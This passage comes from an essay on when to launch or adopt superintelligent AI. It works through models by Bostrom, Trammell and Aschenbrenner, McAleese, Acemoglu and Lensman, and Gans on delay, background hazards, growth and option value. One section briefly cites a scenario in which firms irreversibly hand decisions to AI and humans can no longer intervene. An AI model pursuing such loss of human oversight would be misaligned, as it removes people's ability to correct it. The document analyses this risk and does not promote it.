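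When the technology is more dangerous at the start, the longest justified delay occurs at a slower pace of research. With a launch risk of 80 percent, the longest delay is about 20 years, which occurs when research removes around 2.5 percent of the risk a year. With a launch risk of 99 percent, Bostrom reports a delay of 58 years when research removes only 0.1 percent a year, and about 36 years when it removes 1 percent.

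When the initial risk is low, research has to be very fast for existing people to gain from any delay. Rearranging the formula shows that they gain only if r exceeds (m₀ − m₁)/p₀ − m₀. Research has to remove at least 2.3 percent of the risk a year if the launch risk starts at 50 percent, about 9 percent if it starts at 20 percent, about 37 percent if it starts at 5 percent, and about 91 percent if it starts at 1 percent. The required rate rises because a smaller risk leaves less for research to remove, while the death rate during the wait is the same. If the measure is instead long-run survival and the background hazard is 0.1 percent, research that removes 2 percent a year is enough to justify some delay even from a launch risk of 5 percent.

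Bostrom published a table of best delays for seven initial risks and seven rates of progress, and a reader who recalculated it found an error. For a launch risk of 95 percent falling by 1 percent a year, the table has 14.3 years, the same as the neighbouring entry for 80 percent. The formula gives

t* = (1/0.01005) × ln(0.95 × 0.03505/0.02429)

which is about 31.4 years. The formula reproduces every other entry, so this looks like a copying mistake and does not affect the argument. It does hide part of the pattern, however, since the delay at that rate of progress should rise from 14 years to 31 and then 36 as the initial risk rises from 80 to 95 and 99 percent.

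All these figures assume that research removes the same fraction of the remaining risk every year. They would also change with discounting, the quality of life after the launch and people's aversion to risk.

### Background hazards that rise or fall

Binder's rule compares the benefit of research with the current background hazard, so it also works when the hazard changes over time. A rising hazard brings the launch forward. In the example where the launch risk starts at 50 percent and research removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, a constant hazard of 0.1 percent a year justified waiting 38 years. If the hazard instead starts at 0.1 percent and grows by 5 percent a year, perhaps because dangerous biological techniques are spreading, it reaches about 0.35 percent after 26 years. By then, another year of research would raise the chance of success by no more than that, so society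 should launch, at a risk of about 3.3 percent instead of 0.9 percent.

A future danger is not by itself a reason to launch today. If another year of research would reduce the risk of the launch by more than the risk that present dangers add during that year, waiting still raises the probability of survival, provided society can launch before the future danger arrives.

A falling hazard is harder to deal with because the year-by-year comparison can give the wrong answer. Suppose the world is in a crisis, with a background hazard of 2 percent a year for the next five years and 0.1 percent a year after that. The launch risk is 20 percent, and research removes 5 percent of the remaining risk each year. In the coming year, research would raise the chance of success by about 1.3 percent, which is less than the hazard, so the comparison seems to favor launching now. Launching now would give an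 80 percent probability of long-run survival, and launching after five years would give only about 76 percent. But once the crisis is over, the yearly gain from research is well above the hazard, and waiting a total of 46 years would give about 85 percent.

There are then two local optima, today and 46 years from now, each better than any other date close to it. Someone who looked only a year ahead would launch now and give up five percentage points of survival probability. Which date is better depends on how long the crisis lasts. The two are equally good if it lasts a little over eight years. If it lasted ten years, waiting through it would lower the probability of survival to about 77 percent, and launching now would be best.

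The launch rule therefore tests only whether a short delay helps. This test is sufficient when the hazard never falls and the benefit of research shrinks steadily, because they can then cross only once. When the hazard is expected to fall, or research is expected to speed up, one has to compare the whole paths of hazard and research over time. A present emergency with a high background hazard therefore favours an early launch only if the hazard will last, or if the launch would otherwise be delayed by just a few years.

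### What happens if ordinary mortality changes

For existing people, the background hazard is mostly disease and ageing, so a medical advance can change the best launch date even if the technology stays the same. With a launch risk of 50 percent falling by 10 percent a year, doubling the death rate to 1/20 would shorten Bostrom's delay from 9.4 years to 4.3. Halving it to 1/80 would lengthen the delay to 15 years, and a 90 percent reduction would lengthen it to 32. If mortality fell to 1/1400 without superintelligence, a launch could no longer extend anyone's life, and under the formula it would be best never to launch.

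Bostrom's own calculations of these cases use a richer model, in which life after a successful launch is also better, people discount the future, and safety research is fastest just after the technology becomes ready. Mortality changes at the moment of readiness. The best delays from that moment, if the technology is ready today, are as follows:

| Launch risk at the start | Mortality stays at 1/40 | Rises to 1/20 | Falls to 1/1400 | Falls to 1/1400, with a lower discount rate |
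|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.6 months | 2.9 months | 4.9 months | 1.3 years |
| 20% | 1.3 years | 6.6 months | 1.3 years | 5.1 years |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 14.9 years |
| 80% | 6.3 years | 2.6 years | 18.0 years | 33.8 years |
| 95% | 6.3 years | 5.0 years | 24.7 years | 41.2 years |

Several entries are the same because research slows after 1.3 years and again after 6.3, which makes those natural times to stop. The discount rate is 3 percent a year in the first three columns of delays and 1.5 percent in the last, so the last column reflects two changes.

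With a 3 percent discount rate, the 35-fold fall in mortality often lengthens the delay by only a few years, because discounting is a second reason not to wait. Together, mortality and discounting mean that each year of delay loses about 5.5 percent of the prize before the medical advance and about 3.1 percent after it, so the advance removes less than half of the loss. At the lower discount rate, the yearly loss falls from 4 percent to about 1.6 percent, and people who start with a high launch risk are willing to wait for decades. They still launch eventually, because life after launch is better even if it isn't longer.

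An expected medical advance can justify waiting even before it has saved anyone. Bostrom considers a case where society becomes confident that age-related decline will slow by 90 percent within five years, and suggests that it might then make sense to launch in 50 years. Five years at today's mortality and 45 years at a tenth of it carry the same total risk as 9.5 years at today's mortality. About 21 percent of people would die before the launch, compared with 71 percent if mortality did not change.

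The year-by-year rule can mislead here too. With a launch risk of 18 percent that falls by 10 percent a year, and no medical advance expected, an immediate launch is best under Bostrom's simple formula and gives an expected life of about 1,150 years. If all mortality will fall by 90 percent in five years, waiting about 23 years raises this slightly, to about 1,180. The first years of waiting reduce expected life, and only the later ones make up for it.

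The likelihood of such an advance therefore matters a good deal, but Bostrom does not estimate it. One reader objected that he models the speed of safety research in great detail but treats medical progress without superintelligence as a side case. Bostrom replied that better longevity medicine would lengthen the best delay, but that progress so far has been slow. In the paper he adds that new treatments need long clinical trials and then years to reach most of the world. He thinks that if mortality changes suddenly around the time the technology becomes ready, it is more likely to rise than fall, for instance because of new bioweapons, swarms of autonomous drones or a major war.

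Bostrom's argument about clinical trials supports a short delay better than it supports a general preference for speed. Trials and distribution take perhaps a decade or two, which is long compared with a pause of months but not compared with the remaining lives of most people now alive. Someone who is 30 and expects effective anti-ageing treatments by 2050 has much less reason to hurry than someone who is 80, whatever their views on AI. He accepts that AI short of superintelligence might speed up this research, and sees that as a reason to hold any pause as late as possible, when such systems are already available.

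### How large the other dangers are

For long-run survival, the case for delay depends on how large the background hazard is. Stephen McAleese collects estimates in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, mostly from Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020). Ord puts the existential risk over a century at about 1 in 10,000 from all natural causes and about 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage. With a small allowance for natural pandemics, these add up to about 0.003 percent a year.

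McAleese supposes that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe. This is between the 90 percent or more that he thinks possible if nobody had worked on safety and Ord's estimate of 10 percent for the century, which assumes a serious effort to reduce the risk. He also guesses that the safety problem would take about 50 years to solve, so each year of work would lower the risk by about one percentage point. That reduction is about 300 times the yearly risk from nature, nuclear war and environmental damage. McAleese calls his estimates very uncertain, but the conclusion that delay reduces total risk would hold even if they were wrong by a factor of ten or even a hundred.

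The same research programme has the opposite implication for existing people. A year of research lowers the launch risk from 50 to 49 percent, which raises the chance of a successful launch by only 2 percent in relative terms, while 2.5 percent of the population dies each year. Immediate launch is therefore best on Bostrom's measure, even though research would eventually remove the risk completely. On the measure of long-run survival, society should wait the full 50 years. Both calculations use the same launch risk and the same rate of progress, so the disagreement does not come from different views about AI.

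The risk from other new technologies is a more serious objection to delay. Ord estimates the risk this century at about 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 from unforeseen technological dangers and 1 in 50 from other human-caused dangers. Together these come to about 8 percent, close to his 10 percent for AI. McAleese concludes that delaying superintelligence lowers total risk if the risk from AI is large compared with the other risks combined, and may raise it if the other risks are larger or growing.

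Comparing totals is a useful first check, because research cannot remove more risk than there is. But Binder's rule is to compare yearly changes, and comparing totals can give the wrong answer. If the launch risk were 50 percent and research could not reduce it, delay would only add to the danger, however small the other risks were. If the launch risk were 5 percent and falling by one point a year, delay would reduce total risk even if the other technologies posed a risk of 8 percent over the century. Spread evenly, that 8 percent is about 0.09 percent a year, less than a tenth of the reduction in risk that McAleese expects from a year of safety research. On his figures, then, the case for delay still holds when these technologies are included.

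The 8 percent may not be spread evenly, though. Much of it could arrive at once, when some dangerous technique becomes widely available. Superintelligence launched before then might protect people against the technique, so that humanity would face only the risk from AI rather than both risks. McAleese calls launching early for this reason a reordering strategy. The drawback is less time for safety research.

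Whether to launch AI before another danger arrives depends on how much the launch risk would fall during a longer wait. If the whole 8 percent risk from other dangers arrives in year 20, and the launch risk starts at 50 percent and falls by one point a year, launching just before year 20 gives a 70 percent probability of survival. Waiting until year 50, when the launch is safe, gives 92 percent. But if the launch risk starts at 10 percent and falls by only a tenth of a point a year, launching just before year 20 gives 92 percent and waiting until year 50 gives about 87 percent. Launching before the other danger is therefore attractive when AI is already fairly safe or when research is reducing the launch risk slowly.

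McAleese prefers to change the order in which technologies arrive by slowing the other dangerous ones and speeding up protective ones, a policy Bostrom named differential technological development. In Binder's terms, this reduces the background hazard instead of moving the launch date, which makes a longer delay easier to justify. It also requires cooperation across many fields and countries. Without that cooperation, McAleese thinks an extra year of delay might still be beneficial, but delays of centuries probably would not be. He expects each further year of safety research to reduce risk by less, until the reduction is smaller than the added risk that another dangerous technology appears during that year.

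The launch risk may not fall during a delay. McAleese points out that computing gets cheaper, so more organisations could afford to build superintelligence, including some without the money for a safety team. War or worsening relations between countries could make them less careful. Genetically enhanced researchers might reduce the risk if their abilities helped more with safety than with building AI. If the dangers grow faster than research can offset them, p(t) rises, and waiting lowers the chance of survival even in a world with no background hazard.

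## The case for speed when risk depends on the level of technology

In the launch models, safety can improve over time. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's basic model, the hazard instead depends only on the level of technology. A world that can build nuclear weapons and engineer pathogens, but has poor defences against both, is as dangerous in the fiftieth year of a standstill as in the first, so delay has a downside and no benefit.

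Aschenbrenner first developed the argument alone, in a 2019 draft and a 2020 working paper. In his model, inventors chose between developing ordinary technology and safety technology, and a larger economy was more dangerous unless safety kept up. In *Securing posterity*, an essay for the magazine Works in Progress, he concluded that if growth stopped, "we would simply stagnate at this high level of risk". The 2024 version, written with Trammell, dropped the inventors, took the path of technology as given, and proved a more general result about moving along that path faster.

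In the latest version of their paper, from December 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that the rate of technological growth that minimizes total risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". Below this rate, faster growth raises consumption and lowers risk, so society has no trade-off to make.

### Crossing a dangerous period faster

Write A for the level of technology and δ(A) for the hazard rate at that level. The cumulative hazard is then

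H = ∫ δ(A) dt

Speed is the advance in technology per year, dA/dt, so a small advance dA takes dA/speed years. Putting that in place of dt gives

H = ∫ [δ(A) / speed] dA

This step changes the variable of integration from date to level of technology. A technology that keeps advancing passes each level exactly once, at whatever pace, so speed affects only how long the world spends at each level. Because speed is in the denominator, going faster through any stretch reduces the total risk.

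Suppose a range of technology levels carries a catastrophe hazard of 1 percent a year, and the world is safe once it has passed through that range. Crossing it in 50 years gives a cumulative hazard of 0.50 and a 61 percent chance of survival. Crossing it in 25 years halves the cumulative hazard to 0.25 and raises the chance of survival to 78 percent.

An acceleration that lowers the total risk may still raise the risk for the people living through it. Suppose the world is at the start of a band of technology levels that has a hazard of 0.2 percent a year and normally takes 50 years to cross. A second 50-year band follows, with a hazard of 1 percent a year, and after that the world is safe. Doubling the speed through the first band brings the second forward by 25 years. The probability of catastrophe in the next 50 years then rises from about 10 to 26 percent, but the cumulative hazard across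 both bands falls from 0.60 to 0.55, and the probability of surviving them rises from 55 to 58 percent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note in slides from January 2025 that concern for the short term can therefore be a reason to slow technology down, even where concern for long-run survival is not.

The result does not apply to a temporary burst of progress after which technology returns to its old path. While it lasts, the burst replaces the hazard of one level of technology with the hazard of a higher level, which raises the total risk if the higher level is more dangerous.

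The argument is also of little use if advanced technology never becomes safe. The area under the hazard curve is then infinite, so catastrophe is eventually certain. A temporary acceleration cannot change that, but a permanent one sometimes can. Suppose the hazard is inversely proportional to the level of technology. If technology grows in proportion to time, the hazard falls as 1/t, too slowly for the area to be finite. If technology grows with the square of time, the hazard falls as 1/t², the area is finite, and civilization has some chance of lasting.

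A permanent standstill keeps the hazard constant, so long-run survival is impossible. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly hazard may well have been lower then, but humanity would have to live through the past century's nuclear standoffs and biological dangers again. They expect that, with enough replays, one would end in catastrophe.

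### Growing rich enough to pay for safety

The change of variables gives no reason to think that later technology will be safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that if progress has made the world more dangerous so far, anyone who speeds it up relies on "the blind hope" that the trend will reverse. They expect a reversal because richer societies are willing to give up more for safety. Risk would rise and later fall as technology advances. They call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the economist Simon Kuznets, who proposed the same shape for inequality in growing economies.

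In the model, A is also the most that society could consume. Society actually consumes a fraction x of it and gives up the rest for safety, for instance by banning risky production methods or paying for pandemic detection. The hazard rate is

δ = constant × A^α × x^β

so that 1 percent more technology raises the hazard by about α percent, and a 1 percent cut in x lowers it by about β percent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that β is above 1, which means that each further sacrifice buys less safety than the one before.

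Growth can make society safer without lowering consumption only if β is larger than α. With α = 1 and β = 2, doubling technology doubles the hazard if x stays the same. But if society keeps consumption at its old level, x halves, which divides the hazard by four and leaves it at half its original level. If β were only 0.5, keeping consumption at its old level would still leave the hazard about 41 percent higher than before, and society could become safe only by giving up consumption altogether.

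Society must also want to buy the safety, which depends on γ, the curvature of utility in Jones's growth model. At the best policy, the well-being gained from slightly higher consumption C equals the expected loss from the risk it adds:

C^(1−γ) = β × δ × V

where V is the value of civilization's future. If γ is above 1, well-being has a ceiling, so V levels off. The left side keeps shrinking as consumption grows, and the hazard must shrink with it. With γ = 1.5, each quadrupling of consumption eventually halves the hazard. With γ = 1, the hazard falls only as 1/t, and with γ below 1 it settles at a constant level, so in both cases catastrophe is certain in the end.

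While people are poor, extra consumption is worth a great deal and the future is worth less, so the planner sacrifices nothing for safety and the hazard rises with technology. Past a certain level of wealth, the planner starts to cut x, and the hazard falls. A simulation uses the values above, with technology growing by 2 percent a year and a present hazard of 0.1 percent. The hazard rises for about 25 more years. In the long run it falls by 0.4 percent a year, while consumption grows by 0.8 percent a year and the rest of the growth goes into safety. The probability of long-run survival from today is about 65 percent. Some of these parameters were chosen to make the curve easy to see.

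Exponential growth is fast enough to give civilization a chance of lasting, but slower growth may not be. With the same parameters, if technology grew as a power of time, that power would have to be above 5.

Expected growth can also make the present safer. A planner who expects a rich future has more to lose from a catastrophe today, so they set stricter safety policy even before the growth arrives. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that raising the level of technology affects safety policy in much the same way as lowering the planner's discount rate by the same proportion. Making people richer might therefore have a similar effect on safety policy to persuading governments to care more about the long term.

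The gain from speed is modest. In the simulation, a sudden ten-year leap in all technology would raise the probability of survival by about 0.7 percentage points, because it would skip ten years, each with a hazard of slightly more than 0.1 percent. A one-year standstill would add about 0.001 to the cumulative hazard, lowering the probability of survival by less than 0.1 percentage points. Even when risk depends on the level of technology, such a pause would be worthwhile if it reduced the later hazard by more than 0.001.

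*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) draws a different lesson from the same literature. It accepts that societies put more weight on safety as they get richer, and takes this as a sign that safety deserves more consideration than faster growth, all else being equal. The two positions are closer than they look, because Trammell and Aschenbrenner say explicitly that they are not arguing against regulation. In their model, growth lowers risk largely by leading to severe regulation sooner.

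### When haste adds danger of its own

So far, the advance itself has carried no risk. If the world crosses one band of technology at speed g, measured in bands per year, the crossing takes 1/g years. With a state hazard of s per year, the total hazard over the crossing is s/g.

If step hazard is proportional to speed, it adds the same amount, c, to the total hazard of the crossing at any speed. The total, s/g + c, therefore still falls as the speed g rises. Step hazard works this way in Jones's 2016 model, where each new technology is a turn of Russian roulette and taking the turns sooner or later doesn't change the odds.

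If step hazard rises more than proportionally with speed, haste has a price. Let the yearly step hazard be k × g². Over 1/g years it adds up to k × g, and the total is

X(g) = s/g + k·g

The derivative, −s/g² + k, is zero at g = √(s/k). At that speed the two parts are equal and the total is 2√(sk). With s = 0.01 and k = 4, the least risky speed is 0.05 bands a year, or 20 years for the crossing:

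| Years to cross | State hazard | Step hazard | Total | Probability of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 35% |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.58 | 56% |
| 25 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.41 | 66% |
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 67% |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 61% |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 43% |

The headline of the 2025 version rests on this kind of result. In a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary for business readers, Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that the risk-minimising growth rate can be finite when step hazard rises steeply with speed, but that it stays positive as long as there is any state risk. 2PM goes further and concludes that slower progress is safer only under "extremely narrow conditions". The formula does not support that conclusion, since any society in the table on course to cross in less than 20 years would be safer if it slowed down somewhat.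 The width of that range depends on k, which nobody has measured.

The least risky speed also depends on how dangerous the present is. If the state hazard were 0.1 percent a year instead of 1 percent, the least risky crossing would take about 63 years, roughly three times as long. Two people who agree about the dangers of haste can therefore recommend very different speeds if they disagree about present risks such as nuclear war.

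Safety policy can shift the balance back towards speed. In the 2024 version, once society has begun to sacrifice consumption for safety, a brief acceleration lowers total step hazard if

ζ < 1 + β/(γ − 1)

where ζ is the power to which the hazard rate varies with speed. With β = 2 and γ = 1.5 the limit is 5, so speed would help even if doubling it multiplied the hazard rate by sixteen. Much of this comes from an assumption that one safety effort covers every experiment under way. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases works like that: two dangerous experiments in the same year need one year of monitoring, and two in successive years need two. Protective equipment does not, because each laboratory has to buy its own. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their formula overemphasises this channel and that other plausible models would probably give other answers.

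Before society starts making sacrifices for safety, the limit is ζ = 1, and haste is harmful if the relation is any steeper. In the simulation of state hazard, society doesn't start making these sacrifices for about another 25 years. Real societies already spend something on safety, so we can't tell from the simulation which limit applies today.

### Whether a standstill would stay dangerous

Efforts to reduce risk could continue during a halt in technology. Governments could negotiate arms control, laboratories could tighten their procedures, and researchers could study existing systems. If these efforts lower the hazard, a halt is less harmful than the basic model implies.

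If the 1 percent hazard in the band shrinks by 5 percent a year through learning alone, a permanent halt accumulates a total hazard of 0.01/0.05 = 0.20 over all future time. The probability of long-run survival is then 82 percent, compared with zero under a constant hazard. Crossing the band is still slightly safer, with a survival probability of 83 percent if it takes 50 years and 87 percent if it takes 25. But doubling the speed now adds less than 4 percentage points, compared with 17 under a constant hazard. A step hazard of 0.06 during the crossing would be enough to make the permanent halt safer than the 25-year crossing.

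Learning that comes with time is an argument against speed when the coming technology is dangerous and waiting would make it less so. Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves give an example. The hazard rate is the level of technology, which raises risk, multiplied by a factor that falls as 1/(1 + t)² as protective policies and tools improve. Protection improves at the same rate however fast technology grows, so faster progress brings each new danger when there is less protection against it. If the hazard rate starts at 0.1 a year and technology stands still, the cumulative hazard is 0.1 and the probability of survival is 90 percent. If technology grows as the square root of 1 + t, the cumulative hazard is 0.2 and the probability of survival is 82 percent. If it grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the cumulative hazard is infinite and the probability of survival is zero.

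They reply that faster technological progress also brings protection sooner, because a planner who weighs safety against consumption tightens policy as technology advances. Slowing down would lower total risk, they write, only if a policy failure were "severe and lasting enough" to outweigh that benefit. They acknowledge that Shulman and Thornley (2024) believe actual policy is far from optimal. They also cite Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk, roughly a millionth of its output. They consider this figure much too low, since it leaves out the consumption that people forgo because of regulation.

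Whether an AI pause stays dangerous depends partly on how people choose to design it, not only on the technology. Gan compares a pause in which all computing power serves customers with one in which the power freed from capability research goes to safety research. In the first, safety knowledge doesn't advance and the hazard stays constant, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume for a halt in technology. In the second, the hazard at a fixed level of capability falls month by month.

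There is less reason to expect safety to improve without anyone working on it. Bostrom, Ord and the astronomer Carl Sagan all suggest that humanity's power is growing faster than its wisdom and that danger will fall when wisdom catches up. According to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, a digest of a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, nobody has made this argument precise, and Thorstad's two attempts to do so are unconvincing. If wisdom did grow steadily with time, that would be a reason to delay.

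### Whether later technology would be safer

Thorstad also rejects the Kuznets curve as a reason for optimism. *Summary: High risk, low reward* objects that the 2020 model ties risk to consumption, whereas the growth of technology plausibly drives the worst risks. A society could restrain its consumption and still be in danger from what it has learned to build. In the 2024 version the hazard rises directly with technology, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe this meets his criticism. It does answer the complaint about consumption, but the curve still turns down only if β is larger than α, which they assume and do not show. They defend the assumption by arguing that, if it is false, speed cannot affect long-run survival anyway.

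A commenter on the 2019 draft of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* objected that the level of consumption is not the key variable. Countries spend on war and dangerous technology because they fear being conquered, the commenter argued, and may keep doing so however rich they become. The model has a single planner, so it leaves out this fear. If this fear drives the hazard, growth would give rivals larger budgets without making them more cautious.

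The case for speed also depends on how high the risk will peak. A reader of *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* suspected that the case fails if the world is still at an early, fairly safe point on the curve and the peak is high enough. Suppose the present hazard is 0.01 percent a year, and that progress leads over a peak with a cumulative hazard of 2 and then to complete safety. Crossing the peak gives humanity a 14 percent chance of surviving for ever. A permanent halt gives no chance of that, but it gives a 90 percent chance of surviving a thousand years, and it would take 20,000 years to accumulate as much hazard as the peak.

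The reader's suspicion is therefore right for any period that people usually plan for, though wrong for survival over infinite time. The choice also doesn't have to be permanent. Waiting a century before the crossing would add only 0.01 to the cumulative hazard. If preparation during that century lowered the hazard of the peak by more than half a percent of its size, the wait would increase even the chance of surviving forever.

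### Speeding up everything or one technology

The change of variables applies when every technology speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner state that it has no implications for speeding up some technologies without the others, such as by supporting vaccines while discouraging the tools for engineering pathogens.

Suppose dangerous biological tools arrive in year 20 and effective defences in year 40, and the risk of catastrophe is 1 percent a year in between and zero at other times. The world is exposed for 20 years, and its chance of survival is 82 percent. If all technology moves twice as fast, the tools arrive in year 10 and the defences in year 20, so the exposure halves and the chance of survival rises to 90 percent. If only the dangerous tools move twice as fast, the exposure grows to 30 years and the chance of survival falls to 74 percent. Delaying only the dangerous tools by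 20 years removes the exposure.

*Existential Risk and Growth* uses a single index of technology, so it cannot represent the last two cases. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 3*, part of a series on Aschenbrenner's 2020 paper, proposes giving sectors such as AI and synthetic biology their own risk parameters. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* suggests that if transformative AI could arrive soon, favouring protective technologies over dangerous ones for a few years could be quite valuable.

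*AI risks are not fundamentally unique* argues that stopping AI would be close to stopping technology as a whole, because AI that can replace human labour will raise economic growth by a factor of ten or more and drive most innovation. It compares pausing AI today with pausing electricity in 1880. If that is right, delaying AI also delays the defences it would have helped to invent, so the world faces its background risk of catastrophe for longer.

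The comparison fits a ban on using AI better than a pause in training stronger models, because existing systems would go on raising output and doing research during a pause. The prediction of tenfold growth also counts against speed once haste is dangerous. In the example with s = 0.01 and k = 4, going ten times faster shortens a 25-year crossing to two and a half years. State hazard almost disappears, but step hazard rises to 1.6, and the probability of survival falls from 66 to 20 percent.

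### When growth keeps raising the hazard

Growiec and Prettner (2025) describe scenarios in which a background hazard rises with consumption after AI has taken over, and nothing brings it back down. In one version the relation is log-linear, and in another the hazard has an upper limit. They expect full automation to push economic growth towards the rate at which computing power accumulates, historically 20 to 30 percent a year, so the hazard could rise quickly.

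Suppose the annual risk of catastrophe starts at 0.1 percent and rises by 0.05 percentage points each time consumption doubles. If consumption grows 2 percent a year, it doubles once in 35 years, and the probability of catastrophe over that time is about 4 percent. If it grows 25 percent a year, it doubles about eleven times in those 35 years, and the probability is 12.5 percent.

Neither economy lasts for ever, since the hazard never falls. Growth makes no difference to long-run survival in this illustration, as the change of variables implies, but slow growth clearly gives civilization a longer life expectancy. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that when γ is below 1, a standstill at a low level of technology may give civilization a longer life expectancy than an acceleration would, although both end in catastrophe.

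Both pairs of economists model a hazard that rises with growth if nobody acts, and in both models a sensible planner would give up a lot of consumption to reduce it. They disagree about whether anyone will be able to make that trade. Growiec and Prettner expect competition to push firms and governments into irreversibly handing their decisions to AI, after which people could no longer interfere with what the AI does. A Kuznets curve requires someone who can still trade consumption for safety when consumption is high, so any safety gained through wealth would have to come before the takeover.

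That may leave too little time. Under the rule derived earlier for γ = 1.5, consumption has to quadruple to halve the hazard, which takes about six years even at 25 percent growth. A full-speed takeoff period in Gan's scenario lasts 18 months. Growth at that rate would raise consumption by 40 percent over the period and justify a hazard about 15 percent lower, but the hazard rate in the scenario rises more than 250-fold.

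## The case for going slowly while the size of the danger is unknown

In the models so far, the planner knows how dangerous the technology is, but nobody knows the risk from advanced AI that precisely. Delay may therefore let people discover how dangerous the technology is before they take a step they cannot undo. Those models leave out this benefit, which exists even if the technology becomes no safer during the wait.

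### The value of keeping the choice open

Suppose a technology will be in use for two periods if society launches it now and for one if society waits. It has an 80 percent chance of being safe and worth 10 per period, and a 20 percent chance of being dangerous and doing 30 of harm per period. Nobody can withdraw it after the launch. Launching now has an expected value of 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 60 = 4, so it is better than never launching. But if society will learn during the first period whether the technology is dangerous, it can wait and launch only if the technology is safe, which has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 = 8.

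Economists call the advantage of keeping a choice open "option value." In the example, waiting would be worth 2 even if nobody learned anything, because society could still launch in the second period. Learning adds the other 6. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, calls the 2 the simple option value and the 6 the quasi-option value, and shows that society should launch now only if that is worth more than the two combined. With these payoffs, launching now is better than never launching if the probability of danger is below 25 percent, but better than waiting only if the probability is below about 14 percent.

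The argument for waiting depends on the launch being irreversible and on society learning about the danger in the meantime. If society could withdraw a dangerous technology after one period, launching now would be worth 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 30 = 10, and waiting would be a mistake. If society learned nothing in the first period, waiting would be worth only 2. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, which traces the idea to work by Arrow and Fisher and by Henry in 1974, also concludes that delay gains nothing if it cannot resolve the uncertainty. Partial knowledge may be enough to justify waiting. If research would expose a dangerous technology with probability q, waiting is worth 2 + 6q, which exceeds the 4 from an irreversible launch now when q is above one third.

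Learning is valuable only because it can change the decision. After the first period, the probability of danger will be either 0 or 100 percent, but on average it will still be 20 percent, so a government that would launch either way gains nothing from the research.

Waiting can also do irreversible harm. The OECD chapter cites climate policy, where postponing controls avoids spending that may prove unnecessary but allows more warming. For AI, the comparable harm comes from the background hazard, the chance that some other danger destroys everything during the wait. If that chance were 10 percent in the first period, the value of waiting in the numerical example would fall from 8 to 7.2.

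The few measurements of option value come from environmental policy. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified more conservation, but mattered much less than ordinary questions such as how to value the forests' benefits to the rest of the world.

### Spreading a technology slowly

Society can adopt a new technology in some sectors of the economy and keep it out of others. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster, which would arrive at a random date and damage every sector using the technology. Only some of those sectors could then switch back. For example, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that language models might be impossible to remove from secondary schools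 even after it became clear that they harmed learning.

This disaster is milder than the catastrophe of the earlier models, because the economy survives it. What people learn is whether it is coming. Let μ (mu) be the probability that there will be a disaster, given that none has happened yet, and λ the rate at which it arrives if there is one. Then

dμ/dt = −λ × μ × (1 − μ)

so every year without a disaster makes people more confident that there will never be one. A sector should switch when the extra output it would gain now exceeds μ × λ × η × L. Here η (eta) is the probability that the sector could not switch back, and L is the present value of what it would lose if it were stuck. Sectors that could do little damage should switch first, and the rest should follow as μ falls.

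Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a 20 percent initial probability of disaster, an average wait of 20 years for the disaster if there is one, and a 50 percent chance that a sector cannot switch back. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The old technology improves by 2 percent a year, and both start at the same quality. Their formula gives the following best rates of adoption:

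| Years without a disaster | Probability of a disaster to come | Sectors switched, if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year | Sectors switched, if it improves by 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8.4% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5.3% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3.3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2.0% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1.2% | 100% | 100% |

Adoption starts slowly and then speeds up. Expected damage is proportional to the probability of disaster, so each time that probability halves, society can tolerate roughly twice as much potential damage in the next sector to adopt the technology.

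The technology that improves faster should take longer to spread, because damage grows with the technology's capabilities. At a discount rate of 4 percent, the present value of losses that grow by 3.8 percent a year shrinks by only 0.2 percent a year, compared with 1.4 percent for losses that grow by 2.6 percent. The total losses from being stuck with the faster-improving technology are therefore about seven times as large in present value. Much of the 60-year figure comes from choosing a growth rate so close to the discount rate, and the model breaks down if the two are equal. When damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster improvement favours faster adoption.

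The decades-long timelines in the table also depend on how slowly people learn about the danger. If a disaster would arrive after two years on average instead of 20, the technology in the 2.6 percent column should reach every sector in less than 12 years, compared with about 43.

Private firms would move faster than this because they bear only part of the damage. They might also switch in the wrong order if the most harmful uses were the most profitable. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a government could improve on the market by banning the technology from the sectors where it could do the most harm until the risk had fallen far enough.

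### When people learn only by using the technology

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn equally fast whether every sector uses the technology or none does. They call this a simplification and defend it by arguing that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. In *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, Joshua Gans (2025) instead assumes that people discover a technology's harms only through its use. In his two-period model, the probability of discovering a harm in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted AI.

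Suppose full use of AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period but would also do damage of 4 if AI is harmful, and that the second period counts for 0.9 as much as the first. Without learning, society should adopt AI only if the probability of harm is below 25 percent. If it can learn from use and then withdraw a harmful AI, full adoption at a probability of 30 percent is worth

1 − 0.3 × 4 + 0.9 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.43

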